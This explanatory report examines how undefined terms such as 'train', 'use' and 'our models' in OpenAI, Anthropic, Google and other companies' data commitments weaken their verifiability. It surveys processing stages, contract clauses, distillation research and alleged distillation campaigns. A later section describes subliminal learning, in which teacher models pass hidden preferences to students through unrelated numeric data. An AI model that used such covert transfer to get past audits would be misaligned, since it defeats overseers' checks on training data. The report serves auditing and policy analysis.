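# How vague verbs such as "train", "use" and "access" make AI company commitments hard to verify

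## What can an AI company do with a document it receives?

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, publish statements about what they do with the text people send them. In a typical one, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells business customers that, by default, "we do not train on any inputs or outputs". Other statements cover who may read a conversation, or which models a company considers too dangerous to release. Each is a commitment, meaning a company's public or contractual statement about what it does, will do or will not do. A commitment is verifiable to the degree that someone who does not trust the company could find out whether the company is keeping it.

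Commitments like these depend on verbs such as "train", "use" or "access", which can cover many technical processes or few. Suppose a researcher pastes an unpublished 2,000-word memo into a chatbot and asks for a summary. At least ten things can then happen to the memo. Some take seconds and leave no trace, while others leave traces that the company cannot easily remove.

### Answering the question

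A chatbot is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define training as the multi-stage process that repeatedly adjusts those weights using examples. They also distinguish the model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The memo may therefore pass through more than one model, each with its own weights.

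To produce the summary, the system splits the memo into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives them to the model with the request. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the summary is complete. This process, called inference, uses the model's weights but doesn't change them, so if the company kept no record, nothing of the memo would remain on its computers after it sent the summary.

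Retrieval adds a step before inference, in which the system fetches stored or online text and puts it into the input. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two versions of this for its chatbot Claude. Paying users can have Claude search their earlier chats, and the search appears on screen as a separate step with links to the old conversations. A memory feature also saves short entries by topic while the user chats and carries them into later conversations. Such an entry could contain the memo's main claim in one sentence, and deleting the original chat would not remove it. OpenAI gives a similar warning about ChatGPT's saved memories and adds that it may keep logs of a deleted memory for up to 30 days.

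### Keeping, scanning and reading

Retention means keeping inputs and outputs after the system has given its answer. How long a company keeps them depends heavily on its reason for doing so. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company normally removes a consumer's chat from back-end storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. But if the user lets Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. It keeps data tied to feedback for five years, and chats that its automated systems flag as breaking its usage policy for up to two years.

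OpenAI also gives consumers a 30-day limit, with exceptions for security, legal reasons, and chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets automatic deletion at 18 months by default and a 72-hour retention period for temporary chats. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have looked at for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. A researcher who deletes the memo the same evening cannot easily tell which of these periods applies.

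Safety classifiers do the flagging. These are models, often small ones, that score how likely a text is to break some rule. The score is a record about the memo, and Anthropic keeps such scores for up to seven years, well after it should have deleted the flagged text. Anthropic applies the same limits to flagged chats in its commercial products. Classifiers also need training. Google lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" among its purposes for processing Gemini conversations, but does not specify whether "updating" means retraining a classifier or, say, editing a list of blocked terms. If it means retraining, a memo could change a classifier's weights without changing the chatbot's.

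People can also read the document. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open consumers' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve model performance. It logs every such access. Google has reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the responses were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. Turning off Google's Keep Activity setting stops future review to improve its services, but not review to protect Google, its users and the public. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a reviewer who worked in the researcher's field might still recognise the memo's ideas.

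A company can also use the memo in an evaluation, a test of how well a model performs. Engineers might give the memo to three candidate models, compare the summaries, and release the model that did best. The memo would then affect which model customers get without changing any model's weights. OpenAI tells developers who choose to share data from its programming interface that the data will inform both evaluation and training.

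### Changing a model

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. If the memo is part of that text, the computer compares the model's prediction for each token with the actual token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p over the memo, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. One memo's effect on any single weight is tiny and is mixed with the effects of all the other text.

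All training after pretraining is called post-training. Fine-tuning updates the model's weights in much the same way as pretraining, but on a smaller, chosen set of data, so a single document has more influence. The training example could be the memo itself, or the memo paired with a good summary that a reviewer wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, people or an automatic check score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The memo may serve only as the prompt, in which case the model isn't trained to predict its text.

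Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's training data could include the chatbot's summary of the memo but not the memo itself, which makes it harder to say whether the company has trained on the memo. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples, so one summary could make up a thousandth of the fine-tuning data.

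A document can go through more than one of these processes. Under Anthropic's current policy on model training, users' chats can become training material in three ways: the user submits them as feedback, the company flags them for breaking its usage policy, or the user opts in. Anthropic says it may use the same material at more than one stage, and again for later models. It excludes deleted chats from future training, but their data stays in training runs already under way and in models that have finished training.

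Side by side, the ten processes compare as follows.

| Process | What the computer calculates | Do any weights change? | Does a copy remain? | Who could read the memo? | What might an outsider see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | The likely next token of the answer, repeatedly | No | Not from this step alone | No one, unless the company keeps a record | The answer |
| Retrieval from a file or "memory" | Which stored text fits the new question; then inference on both | No | Yes: the file, old chat or memory entry | The user; staff with access to storage | Sometimes a visible search step, a link or an entry in the settings |
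| Retention in logs | Nothing; the system saves the text | No | Yes, for days to years | Authorised staff and contractors; authorities with a legal demand | The company's stated retention period |
| Safety classifier | A score for likely rule-breaking | Not during the scan; a classifier's weights change if the company later trains it on the memo | The score, and the text if flagged | Staff who investigate flags | A refusal or a suspended account; usually nothing |
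| Human review | Nothing; a person reads and rates | Not by itself | Yes, with the reviewer's ratings | Reviewers, including contractors | Nothing |
| Evaluation | Candidate models' answers about the memo, and their scores | No | Yes, in a test set | Staff who build and check tests | At most an average score |
| Fine-tuning | Prediction errors on the memo, or on a model answer about it | Yes | In the dataset; perhaps traces in the weights | Staff who prepare the data | A later model that repeats the memo's content, or nothing |
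| Reinforcement learning | Scores for several answers about the memo | Yes | In the dataset | Raters; staff who prepare the data | Slightly different answers, with no visible link to the memo |
| Distillation | The student's prediction errors on the teacher's answer | Yes, the student's | The answer; not necessarily the memo | Staff who prepare the data | A student whose answers resemble the teacher's |
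| Pretraining | Prediction errors on every token of the memo | Yes | In the dataset; perhaps traces in the weights | Staff who filter the data | A later model that completes a rare phrase from the memo, or nothing |

### Weights, input and storage

The memo can affect a model's answers while stored in a database, as part of the model's input or through the model's weights. A database holds an exact copy that someone can search for and delete. The input also holds an exact copy, but only while the model works on the conversation, and it affects only that conversation. The weights are numbers that the memo helped to shape, along with a great deal of other text. They contain no file to find, and they affect the answers that everyone who uses the model gets.

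OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that models do not keep copies of their training data, and Anthropic writes that its models "do not store text like a database". Both companies remove duplicated passages to stop their models from repeating training text, and Anthropic also randomises certain sequences. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may bring up personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet. These precautions are consistent with the companies' statements, because a model can contain no copy of a passage and still produce it word for word if training has made each word the most probable continuation of the words before it. A model is unlikely to reproduce a memo that went through training once, but more likely to do so if colleagues have posted the same memo on twenty websites.

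Suppose that six months later the researcher asks the chatbot a related question, and the reply contains the memo's central conjecture. The same reply could have come about in several ways. The company may have trained the model on the memo. A memory entry may have put the conjecture into the model's input, or the system may have found it by searching the old chats. A colleague may have posted it online, where a web search picked it up. Or the model may have put together the same idea from the published papers that the researcher had been reading.

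The researcher can partly narrow down where the conjecture came from. Claude's chat search is visible when it runs, so if it doesn't appear, the researcher can rule out that mechanism but no others. A better test is to switch off memory and chat search and ask again in a fresh chat. If the conjecture disappears, stored data was probably the source, although the same question often gets different answers anyway because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If it stays, the model's weights, the web and coincidence are all still possible explanations. The test also works only if the switches do what the company says they do, which is what a distrustful user wants to find out.

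Pretraining takes weeks or months, so a conjecture that reappears the morning after the researcher pasted the memo almost certainly did not come through pretraining. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers often update released models by continual fine-tuning, so outsiders cannot be sure that the model's weights have stayed the same since then.

### What a checkable commitment needs

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could support their claims, defines verifiable claims as statements that are precise enough to be falsifiable and that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely, though not necessarily certain. To be verifiable in this sense, a company's commitment needs a settled meaning, evidence that would differ if the statement were false, and someone who can obtain that evidence.

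A complete access log at OpenAI would show whether any employee had opened the memo, but the researcher cannot see the log. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information would not fully close gaps of this kind, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes independent auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information. Users therefore do not need to obtain the evidence themselves, provided they have good reason to trust whoever does.

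If a commitment's verb is undefined, even an auditor who has every log and dataset, and knows exactly what happened to a document, can't tell whether the company kept its word. For example, a company might promise the researcher, "We do not train on your documents." It then uses the memo to adjust the weights of a safety classifier and to test three candidate chatbots before deciding which one to release. The chatbot's own weights never change in response to the memo. If "train" means adjusting the chatbot's weights, the company kept its promise. If it means adjusting any model's weights, the company broke its promise by adjusting the classifier. If it covers every stage of developing a model, comparing the candidates broke the promise too.

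The companies' documents can support more than one of these readings. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) described training as two steps, pretraining and post-training, and listed research as a separate purpose. Anthropic's current policy describes how the company uses personal information at each stage of training, and lists building tools to detect harmful content, safety testing, and research for publication among those stages. A test that does not change the model's weights is not training under the definition Bengio and colleagues give.

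OpenAI uses both "improve" and "train" without defining either. On its page about model performance, it promises business customers that by default it does not *train* on their inputs and outputs, while on its page about sharing developer data, it promises that by default it does not use them to *improve* its models. If OpenAI chose between three candidate chatbots by comparing their summaries of a customer's memo, it would arguably break the second promise but not the first.

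## What does "we do not train on your data" rule out?

OpenAI makes this promise to its business customers in at least three versions of different strength. On its enterprise privacy page, OpenAI promises only not to train on their data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* also rules out "improving" its models with the data. The contract that businesses accept, the Services Agreement, is stricter than both. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI agrees to use customers' content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It also agrees not to use the content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, records the same clause.

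Someone who reads only the first version will underestimate what OpenAI has promised. Short versions more often leave out exceptions, so readers overestimate the promise.

### Businesses get a promise, consumers get a setting

Businesses usually get an opt-in arrangement, where the company trains on their data only if they agree, while consumers usually get an opt-out arrangement, where it trains on their data unless they object.

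Most of the evidence on consumers comes from a Stanford University study. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents about the chatbot. They then opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the policies they found in the sign-up process, the interface and the settings. This gave them 28 documents, including FAQ pages. They labelled the contents by hand, using categories from California's consumer privacy law, a few from European law, and new ones for practices specific to language models. A second team member checked each person's labels.

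They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in the interface of Amazon's chatbot Nova, under which Amazon may keep and review interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". Their comparison table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

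Other companies wrote that they "may" train on chats, so they reserve the right to do so without revealing whether they do. King and colleagues assume that a company trains on chats unless it explicitly denies it. This is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it can't establish what went into any particular training run.

Even specialists found the documents hard to classify. King and colleagues write that Google offers no clear route to opt out, but their table lists Google as having an opt-out mechanism. They had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. None of the six companies they studied explained in detail how it stores and processes chats, or whether everything in them, including the chatbot's memory and written reasoning, goes into training when the user hasn't opted out. The companies also didn't make clear when, or whether, they separate chats from users'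 identities. Only Microsoft listed kinds of personal data that it removes from chats before training, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Anthropic has made the largest change since May 2025, and the researchers took it into account before publication. Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if the user had opted in, apart from its exceptions for feedback and flagged chats. In August 2025 it announced new terms, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as "giving users the choice". Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

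Anthropic's documents still describe training on consumer chats as both opt-out and opt-in. Under the consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, Anthropic may train on chats "unless you opt out of training through your account settings". According to its help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, it may do so if "you choose to allow us". Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude, so the change was not hidden from them. But a user who reads only the help page could reasonably think that doing nothing keeps their chats out of training, when the terms allow it by default. According to ConductAtlas, the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 keeps the opt-out arrangement.

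By default, Anthropic does not train on data from business accounts, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The table below gives current terms for OpenAI and Anthropic, and what King and colleagues found in May 2025 for Google, Microsoft and Meta.

| Account | Does the company train on chats by default? | How can the customer change this? | What does the company leave out of training? |
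|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes | Opt out in the settings or the privacy portal | Temporary chats, unless the user saves them |
| OpenAI, business | No | Opt in to sharing data | Inputs and outputs, unless the customer shares them |
| Anthropic, consumer | Yes, under the consumer terms | Turn off the training setting | Incognito chats; raw files from connected services such as Google Drive |
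| Anthropic, business | No | Opt in, or send feedback | Inputs and outputs, unless the customer shares them |
| Google, consumer (King and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear: the researchers' text and table disagree | Chats of users aged 13 to 18, unless they opt in |
| Microsoft, consumer (King and colleagues) | Yes | Opt out | Contents of uploaded files; chats of signed-in users under 18 |
| Meta, consumer (King and colleagues) | Yes | No clear route | Private messages on Meta's other products |

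Which rules apply depends more on the type of account than on the type of work. Anthropic applies its consumer rules to anyone who uses Claude Code, its programming tool, through a personal subscription. An engineer who uses a personal subscription at work therefore sends the employer's code under consumer terms, even if the employer has a business contract with Anthropic.

### "We"

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain one sentence on training: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." The contract defines "Anthropic" as Anthropic Ireland for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and as Anthropic, PBC for everyone else. Taken literally, the terms give a law firm in Paris a promise from the Irish company but none from the American one.

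The confidentiality clause closes most of this gap. It makes customers' inputs and outputs confidential information, which Anthropic may share only with employees, agents and advisers who need it and accept equally strict duties. Anthropic is also responsible for what those people do. So the American company couldn't freely train on the Paris firm's memos, but the firm has to read two clauses together to learn this.

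OpenAI's promise not to develop or improve its services with customers' content is in its main agreement, which defines "OpenAI" as the contracting company. The addendum that governs how it processes business customers' personal data covers more companies, because OpenAI signs it for itself and "on behalf of its Affiliates, as appropriate", meaning related companies.

Cloud providers are a larger gap. A business can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which Amazon and Google host and manage. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that Anthropic normally has no access to the customer's inputs and outputs under this arrangement, and they disclaim responsibility for the cloud platforms. Anthropic can easily keep its promise not to train on data it doesn't have, but the customer needs a separate promise from the cloud provider that has it.

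OpenAI may also send selected portions of consumers' content to outside companies for "data annotation and safety purposes". Annotation means adding labels or ratings to text, often to prepare it for training or testing. These companies have confidentiality duties to OpenAI. If one of them secretly trained its own model on a user's memo, it would breach those duties, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had not trained on the memo.

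### "Train"

Anthropic's business contract defines inputs and outputs but not training. Its supplementary terms suggest that training includes fine-tuning, because they exempt a customer's own fine-tuning from "the prohibition on training in the Agreement", provided that the training is solely for the customer's use. It is unclear which prohibition this means, since the contract bars Anthropic from training on customers' content and bars customers from using Claude to train competing models. Either way, the exemption would be unnecessary if fine-tuning did not count as training.

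The same reasoning probably applies to reward models. A reward model is trained to predict how human raters would score an answer, and developers use its scores to adjust the chatbot during reinforcement learning. Suppose a rater marks a summary of a customer's memo as poor, and Anthropic trains a reward model on the memo, the summary and the mark. Anthropic has then trained a model on customer content, which the contract explicitly forbids, even though the chatbot's weights have not yet changed.

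It is less clear whether the promise covers safety classifiers. For consumer accounts, Anthropic allows itself to use flagged chats for "training models for use by our Safeguards team", which works to detect violations of its usage policy. Since Anthropic calls this training, a business customer could argue that the contract's ban on training "models" covers classifiers too.

A business customer of OpenAI has a harder case to make. If an epidemiologist's memo wrongly triggers a classifier meant to detect work on biological weapons, engineers might correct the label and retrain the classifier on the memo. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI's agreement allows this. It lets the company use customers' content as necessary to "prevent abuse", which could include the retraining. But the next sentence forbids using the content to improve the services without explicit agreement,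 and a classifier that makes fewer mistakes improves the service.

A bare promise not to train would ordinarily allow tests like the comparison of three candidate chatbots. OpenAI's contract rules them out, because choosing a better version is part of developing the service. Anthropic's sentence on training does not clearly rule them out, but its confidentiality clause lets the company use customers' content only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Comparing two unreleased models on a customer's memo does not easily fit either purpose.

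A general confidentiality clause gives Anthropic's business customers more protection against the use of their data in tests than the sentence about training does. Consumers have no comparable contract, so the difference between training and testing matters more for them.

### "Our models"

Anthropic's business contract uses the unqualified word "models", the broadest object for "train" that a company could choose. OpenAI usually uses "our models", which excludes models that belong to someone else.

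Some promises are much narrower. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the research firm Forrester, reports that when Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models in 2026, it promised not to train "new Claude models" on that data. That wording alone would allow Anthropic to train a safety classifier that isn't called Claude. The broader ban in the business contract presumably still applies, since the supplementary terms for these models permit retention and safety reviews but do not mention training.

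Microsoft's wording about minors has a similar limit. In May 2025 it said that it did not "train Copilot", its chatbot, on data from signed-in users under 18. This statement names only Copilot, so it would not cover a Microsoft model with another name. King and colleagues took it to mean that Microsoft does not build language models with such data, which may well be true but goes further than the statement.

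Google warned users of its Gemini chatbot not to enter anything they wouldn't want the company to use to improve its "products, services, and machine-learning technologies". Machine learning covers any program that improves by finding patterns in data, including spam filters, speech recognisers and systems that rank search results. A company that promised only not to train large language models on a user's chats could still use those chats to train all of these other systems. Meta's privacy policy gave the example that users' videos can help train its products to recognise objects such as trees.

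Anthropic states in the consumer version of *Is my data used for model training?* that incognito chats "are not used to improve Claude", even if the user has turned the training setting on. A classifier for the Safeguards team is arguably not Claude, and Anthropic does not make clear whether it could use a flagged incognito chat to help train one.

### "Your data"

Companies usually treat feedback separately from other data. If someone with a Claude business account clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, Anthropic stores the entire conversation and may train its models on it. It first removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs. The stored conversation excludes raw files from connected services but includes anything the user copied from them into the chat. An employee who pastes in a confidential memo and clicks thumbs-down on a poor summary may therefore release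 the memo for training. The owner of a team or enterprise plan can switch the buttons off.

This exception is easier to find on Anthropic's help page than in its contract. The contract's sentence on training contains no exception for feedback. A separate clause lets Anthropic use "feedback regarding the Services" but doesn't specify whether a customer's memo counts as feedback if someone rates the answer below it. OpenAI's business contract also lets the company use feedback without restriction. On its page about model improvement, OpenAI treats giving feedback in the Playground, its testing page for developers, as opting in.

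The "you" who decides whether to allow training may also not be the person who types the text. Businesses that join Anthropic's Development Partner Program let the company train on their data. According to Anthropic, the setting applies to all members of the organisation, so an administrator may opt in an engineer who would never have agreed to share code. Anthropic also says it may store the data for up to two years. The programme covers only Claude Code sessions that run through Anthropic's own programming interface, although the supplementary terms describe the permission more broadly, as covering data the customer submits to the services.

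Metadata is information about a conversation other than its content, such as when it took place and how long it was. Anthropic's business contract bans training on "Customer Content", which it defines as inputs and outputs, so the ban doesn't cover metadata. Under its terms for customers using Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic (2024) received "Usage Data", which included the volume of a customer's use but excluded content, to check compliance and understand how the service performed. ConductAtlas quotes a broader statement from Google Cloud, which says it evaluates "Service Data" to improve its services. A company could train a program on such data to forecast demand without breaking its promise about content. The forecasts might still be revealing, for instance if a law firm's use of the chatbot triples in the week before a merger.

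A promise not to train on your data may not cover de-identified text. In the 2025 policies that King and colleagues studied, Anthropic reserved the right to train on personal data in "aggregated or de-identified form", and OpenAI reserved the right to use such data to improve its services. Aggregation turns many chats into totals or averages, from which it is usually hard to recover a particular memo. De-identification may remove only the author's name and account number and leave every idea in the memo intact. It also doesn't always hide the author. King and colleagues describe an investigation in which reporters interviewed contractors who reviewed chats for Meta, and identified at least one user from chat data the contractors had shared. A related question, which also arises in distillation, is whether rewriting the memo as artificial training text would make it someone else's data.

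Promises about data also depend on dates. When a consumer opts out, OpenAI stops training on new conversations, but a memo pasted in last month may remain available for training. Anthropic applied its 2025 consumer terms to "new or resumed" chats, so asking one more question in an old conversation brought it under the new rules. Anthropic's business customers have better protection because, although the company can change their contract with 30 days' notice, the changes do not apply retroactively.

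### Which exceptions could a reader foresee?

Companies give reasons for these exceptions. OpenAI argues that users' content makes its models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' problems. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms, it told users that sharing their chats would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

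Those arguments support inviting people to share data, but Anthropic's exception for flagged chats overrides a refusal. The best case for it is that people who misuse a chatbot have the most to gain from opting out. If someone writing scam emails could keep them out of the classifier's training data by changing a setting, the classifier would learn mainly from people who weren't misusing the chatbot. That justifies training classifiers on flagged chats, but Anthropic has reserved the right to do more. The consumer terms that ConductAtlas quotes also allow it to train models on flagged chats to "advance our safety research". The superseded privacy policy allowed it to use flagged content to train both classifiers and "internal generative models", which produce text as a chatbot does. The current wording, "models for use by our Safeguards team", does not exclude generative models.

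An engineer who sees only a thumbs-down on a summary can't tell what was wrong with it, and usually needs the document it summarized to find out. This justifies keeping the conversation long enough to investigate the complaint, but it is a weaker reason to keep the conversation for up to five years, as Anthropic does, or to train future models on it.

How easily people can foresee an exception depends on where the company discloses it and what they are doing at the time. A business that joins a data-sharing programme knows it is sharing data. Someone who attaches a conversation to a bug report should expect the company to read it, and perhaps to learn from it. Most people probably expect an online service to investigate abuse. OpenAI's limit on past conversations is less obvious, but the company states it on the same page as the instructions for opting out.

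Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in an Anthropic business account can make the whole conversation available for training. The company discloses this on its help page, which also shows what users see when they click. But an employee may click without having read that page, and the employer's lawyer, who relied on the contract, may not know the button exists.

The exception for flagged chats is also hard to foresee, because the opt-out setting appears to turn off all training. Even users who read the terms can't tell whether the exception has applied to them. Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers sometimes flag harmless text, and the user usually sees no sign of it. The epidemiologist with a personal Claude account could opt out, never break a rule, and have no way of knowing that Anthropic had trained a model on the memo anyway.

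## Does training on a model's outputs count as training on the data behind them?

Even if a company removed all of these exceptions and never put a customer's memo into a training dataset, the memo could still influence the company's next model, because developers also train models on other models' outputs. Leading AI companies "routinely distill their own models" to make smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

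The promise "we did not train on your data" could then mean only that the memo itself was not among the new model's training examples, or also that the memo played no part in producing them.

### How distillation works

The teacher and the student process the same text. At each position, both models calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The computer measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, then adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer. The teacher's weights stay as they are. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, use a standard formula for the gap:

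L = T² × Σ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

Here p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, q(i) is the student's, and Σ sums over every token in the vocabulary. Setting the temperature, T, above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks unlikely tokens. The factor T² keeps the adjustments to the student from shrinking as the temperature rises. L is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. If only two tokens were possible, and the teacher gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gave them 0.5 each, L would be about 0.19 at a temperature of 1.

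Soft distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's full output probabilities, which companies rarely show to outsiders. In hard distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary text. Anyone with a chatbot account can collect such answers.

### A teacher that has trained on the memo

A company that has promised not to train any model on the memo breaks that promise under either reading as soon as it fine-tunes a teacher on the memo. The readings lead to different conclusions when the promise didn't cover the teacher. For example, a consumer might let Anthropic train on a chat and delete the chat only after Anthropic has finished training a model on it. If Anthropic then trains a new model on that model's outputs, it has kept the chat out of the new model's training under the narrow reading but not under the broad one.

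Borkar and colleagues measured how much of a teacher model's training text its student memorises. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million passages from the web, then distilled it into a student with 1.4 billion. They also trained a comparison model of the student's size directly on the passages. To test for memorisation, they gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the comparison model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but the comparison model had not, the student memorised only 18, or 50 with hard distillation.

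The distillation data for these students contained the same passages the teacher had trained on, but a customer's memo might not contain them. In a variant closer to the customer's case, the researchers kept the same teacher but removed from the distillation data the 706 passages that the student had memorised. The next student memorised only four passages. This suggests that a student rarely learns a passage word for word unless it is also in the distillation data.

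In machine translation, however, a model trained on another model's outputs can memorise more of the original data than one trained on that data directly. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared student models trained on a teacher model's translations with models of the same size trained on the original ones. The students memorised 3.4% more of the original data by exact matches and 57% more by another measure. So this kind of training, called distillation, doesn't reliably filter out a customer's wording. Tests for exact repetition would also miss a student that had learned the argument in a customer's memo but expressed it in other words.

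### Text written from the memo

A company could also put the memo into a model's input, ask for twenty questions and answers about it, and train a new model on those. The training data might not contain any of the memo's sentences, but all twenty answers might include its central conjecture. The promise would then be true only on the narrow reading. This is probably the most damaging indirect route for a researcher who cares more about the idea than the wording, because the model that writes the examples has the whole memo in its input.

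Business contracts offer some protection. Anthropic's contract bars the company from training on a summary that the customer asked for, but arguably not on questions that Anthropic later generated from the customer's data for its own purposes. The contract's confidentiality clause probably prohibits training on those questions. OpenAI's contract clearly prohibits OpenAI from doing the same, because it bars the company from using customers' content to develop its services.

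Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, then trained on Claude's responses. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. If this is true, each developer could say that it had trained on Claude's words and not its users', though few of those users would consider that an honest answer.

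### Summaries and insights

A company can learn from chats without training on any text about those chats. Suppose it runs a model over 100,000 chats and finds that its chatbot often drops the caveats when it summarises research. It then pays people to write 5,000 example summaries that keep them. The promise is true on the narrow reading but, strictly speaking, false on the broad one, because the researcher's memo was in one of the 100,000 chats behind that finding.

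In this case the broad reading seems too strict. The new examples contain nothing from the memo, and a company that followed the broad reading could hardly fix a fault that customers' chats had revealed. But an "insight" can also come from a single person's chats. An insight that a user believes one protein regulates another is a paraphrase of the memo, and training on it passes on the idea. Policies that let companies train on "aggregated or de-identified" data could cover both kinds of insight. OpenAI's contract with business customers arguably rules out even the harmless kind.

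### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

Someone who reads questions and answers about the memo can at least see what they are about, but a model's outputs can also pass on a trait without any visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue short sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those sequences, which never mentioned the animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal and even wrote "Purrfect!" *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes later experiments with owls, in which students also mentioned owls in answers to everyday questions.

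The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same base model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). This is probably because two copies of a model respond to training in similar ways. Adjusting the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers better also tends to make the rest of its behaviour more like the teacher's. A model with different starting weights can learn the same numbers without that side effect. However, Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that traits can pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. A company that builds several products from one base model would often meet the same-base condition anyway.

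In the original experiments, the teacher often got its preference from an instruction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) is closer to the case of a customer's document, because it fine-tuned a small teacher model on artificial documents that expressed a preference. Students that never trained on those documents still acquired the preference. In one version, they did so by writing continuations of ordinary text, which the teacher graded. The size of the effect varied widely depending on how the teacher was fine-tuned. Training the students for longer could strengthen the effect, but it also made them worse at predicting text.

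Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they fine-tuned them through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works. The later researchers therefore studied open models.

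None of this shows that a fact from a customer's memo could pass through a list of numbers. A model already has a concept of cats, so the training only has to make it mention them more often, but an unpublished conjecture links several things in a way that is new to the model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a more complex belief, "AI is superior to humans", did not pass from a teacher model that had received it as an instruction. Even simple preferences passed in only one of the four models tested. The researchers then developed a stronger method, so these failures may not be the limit of what can pass.

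The experiments show that an auditor cannot rule out a document's influence by reading the student's training data. The auditor would find only numbers, and would also need to know which model generated them and what that model was trained on. The EU's disclosure rules cover distillation, but an auditor could not trace a single memo through several models using a public summary of training data.

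### When outsiders train on a company's outputs

AI companies interpret "training" broadly when other developers train on their models' outputs. Anthropic's terms bar customers from using Claude to train competing models, and in February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it attributed further campaigns to seven developers based in China. The table combines its February figures with the September ones, most of which come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In the table, an exchange is a prompt and Claude's answer.

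| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure given by EconoTimes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
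| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to intensity. DeepSeek's daily rate in September's figures was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was about half as large.

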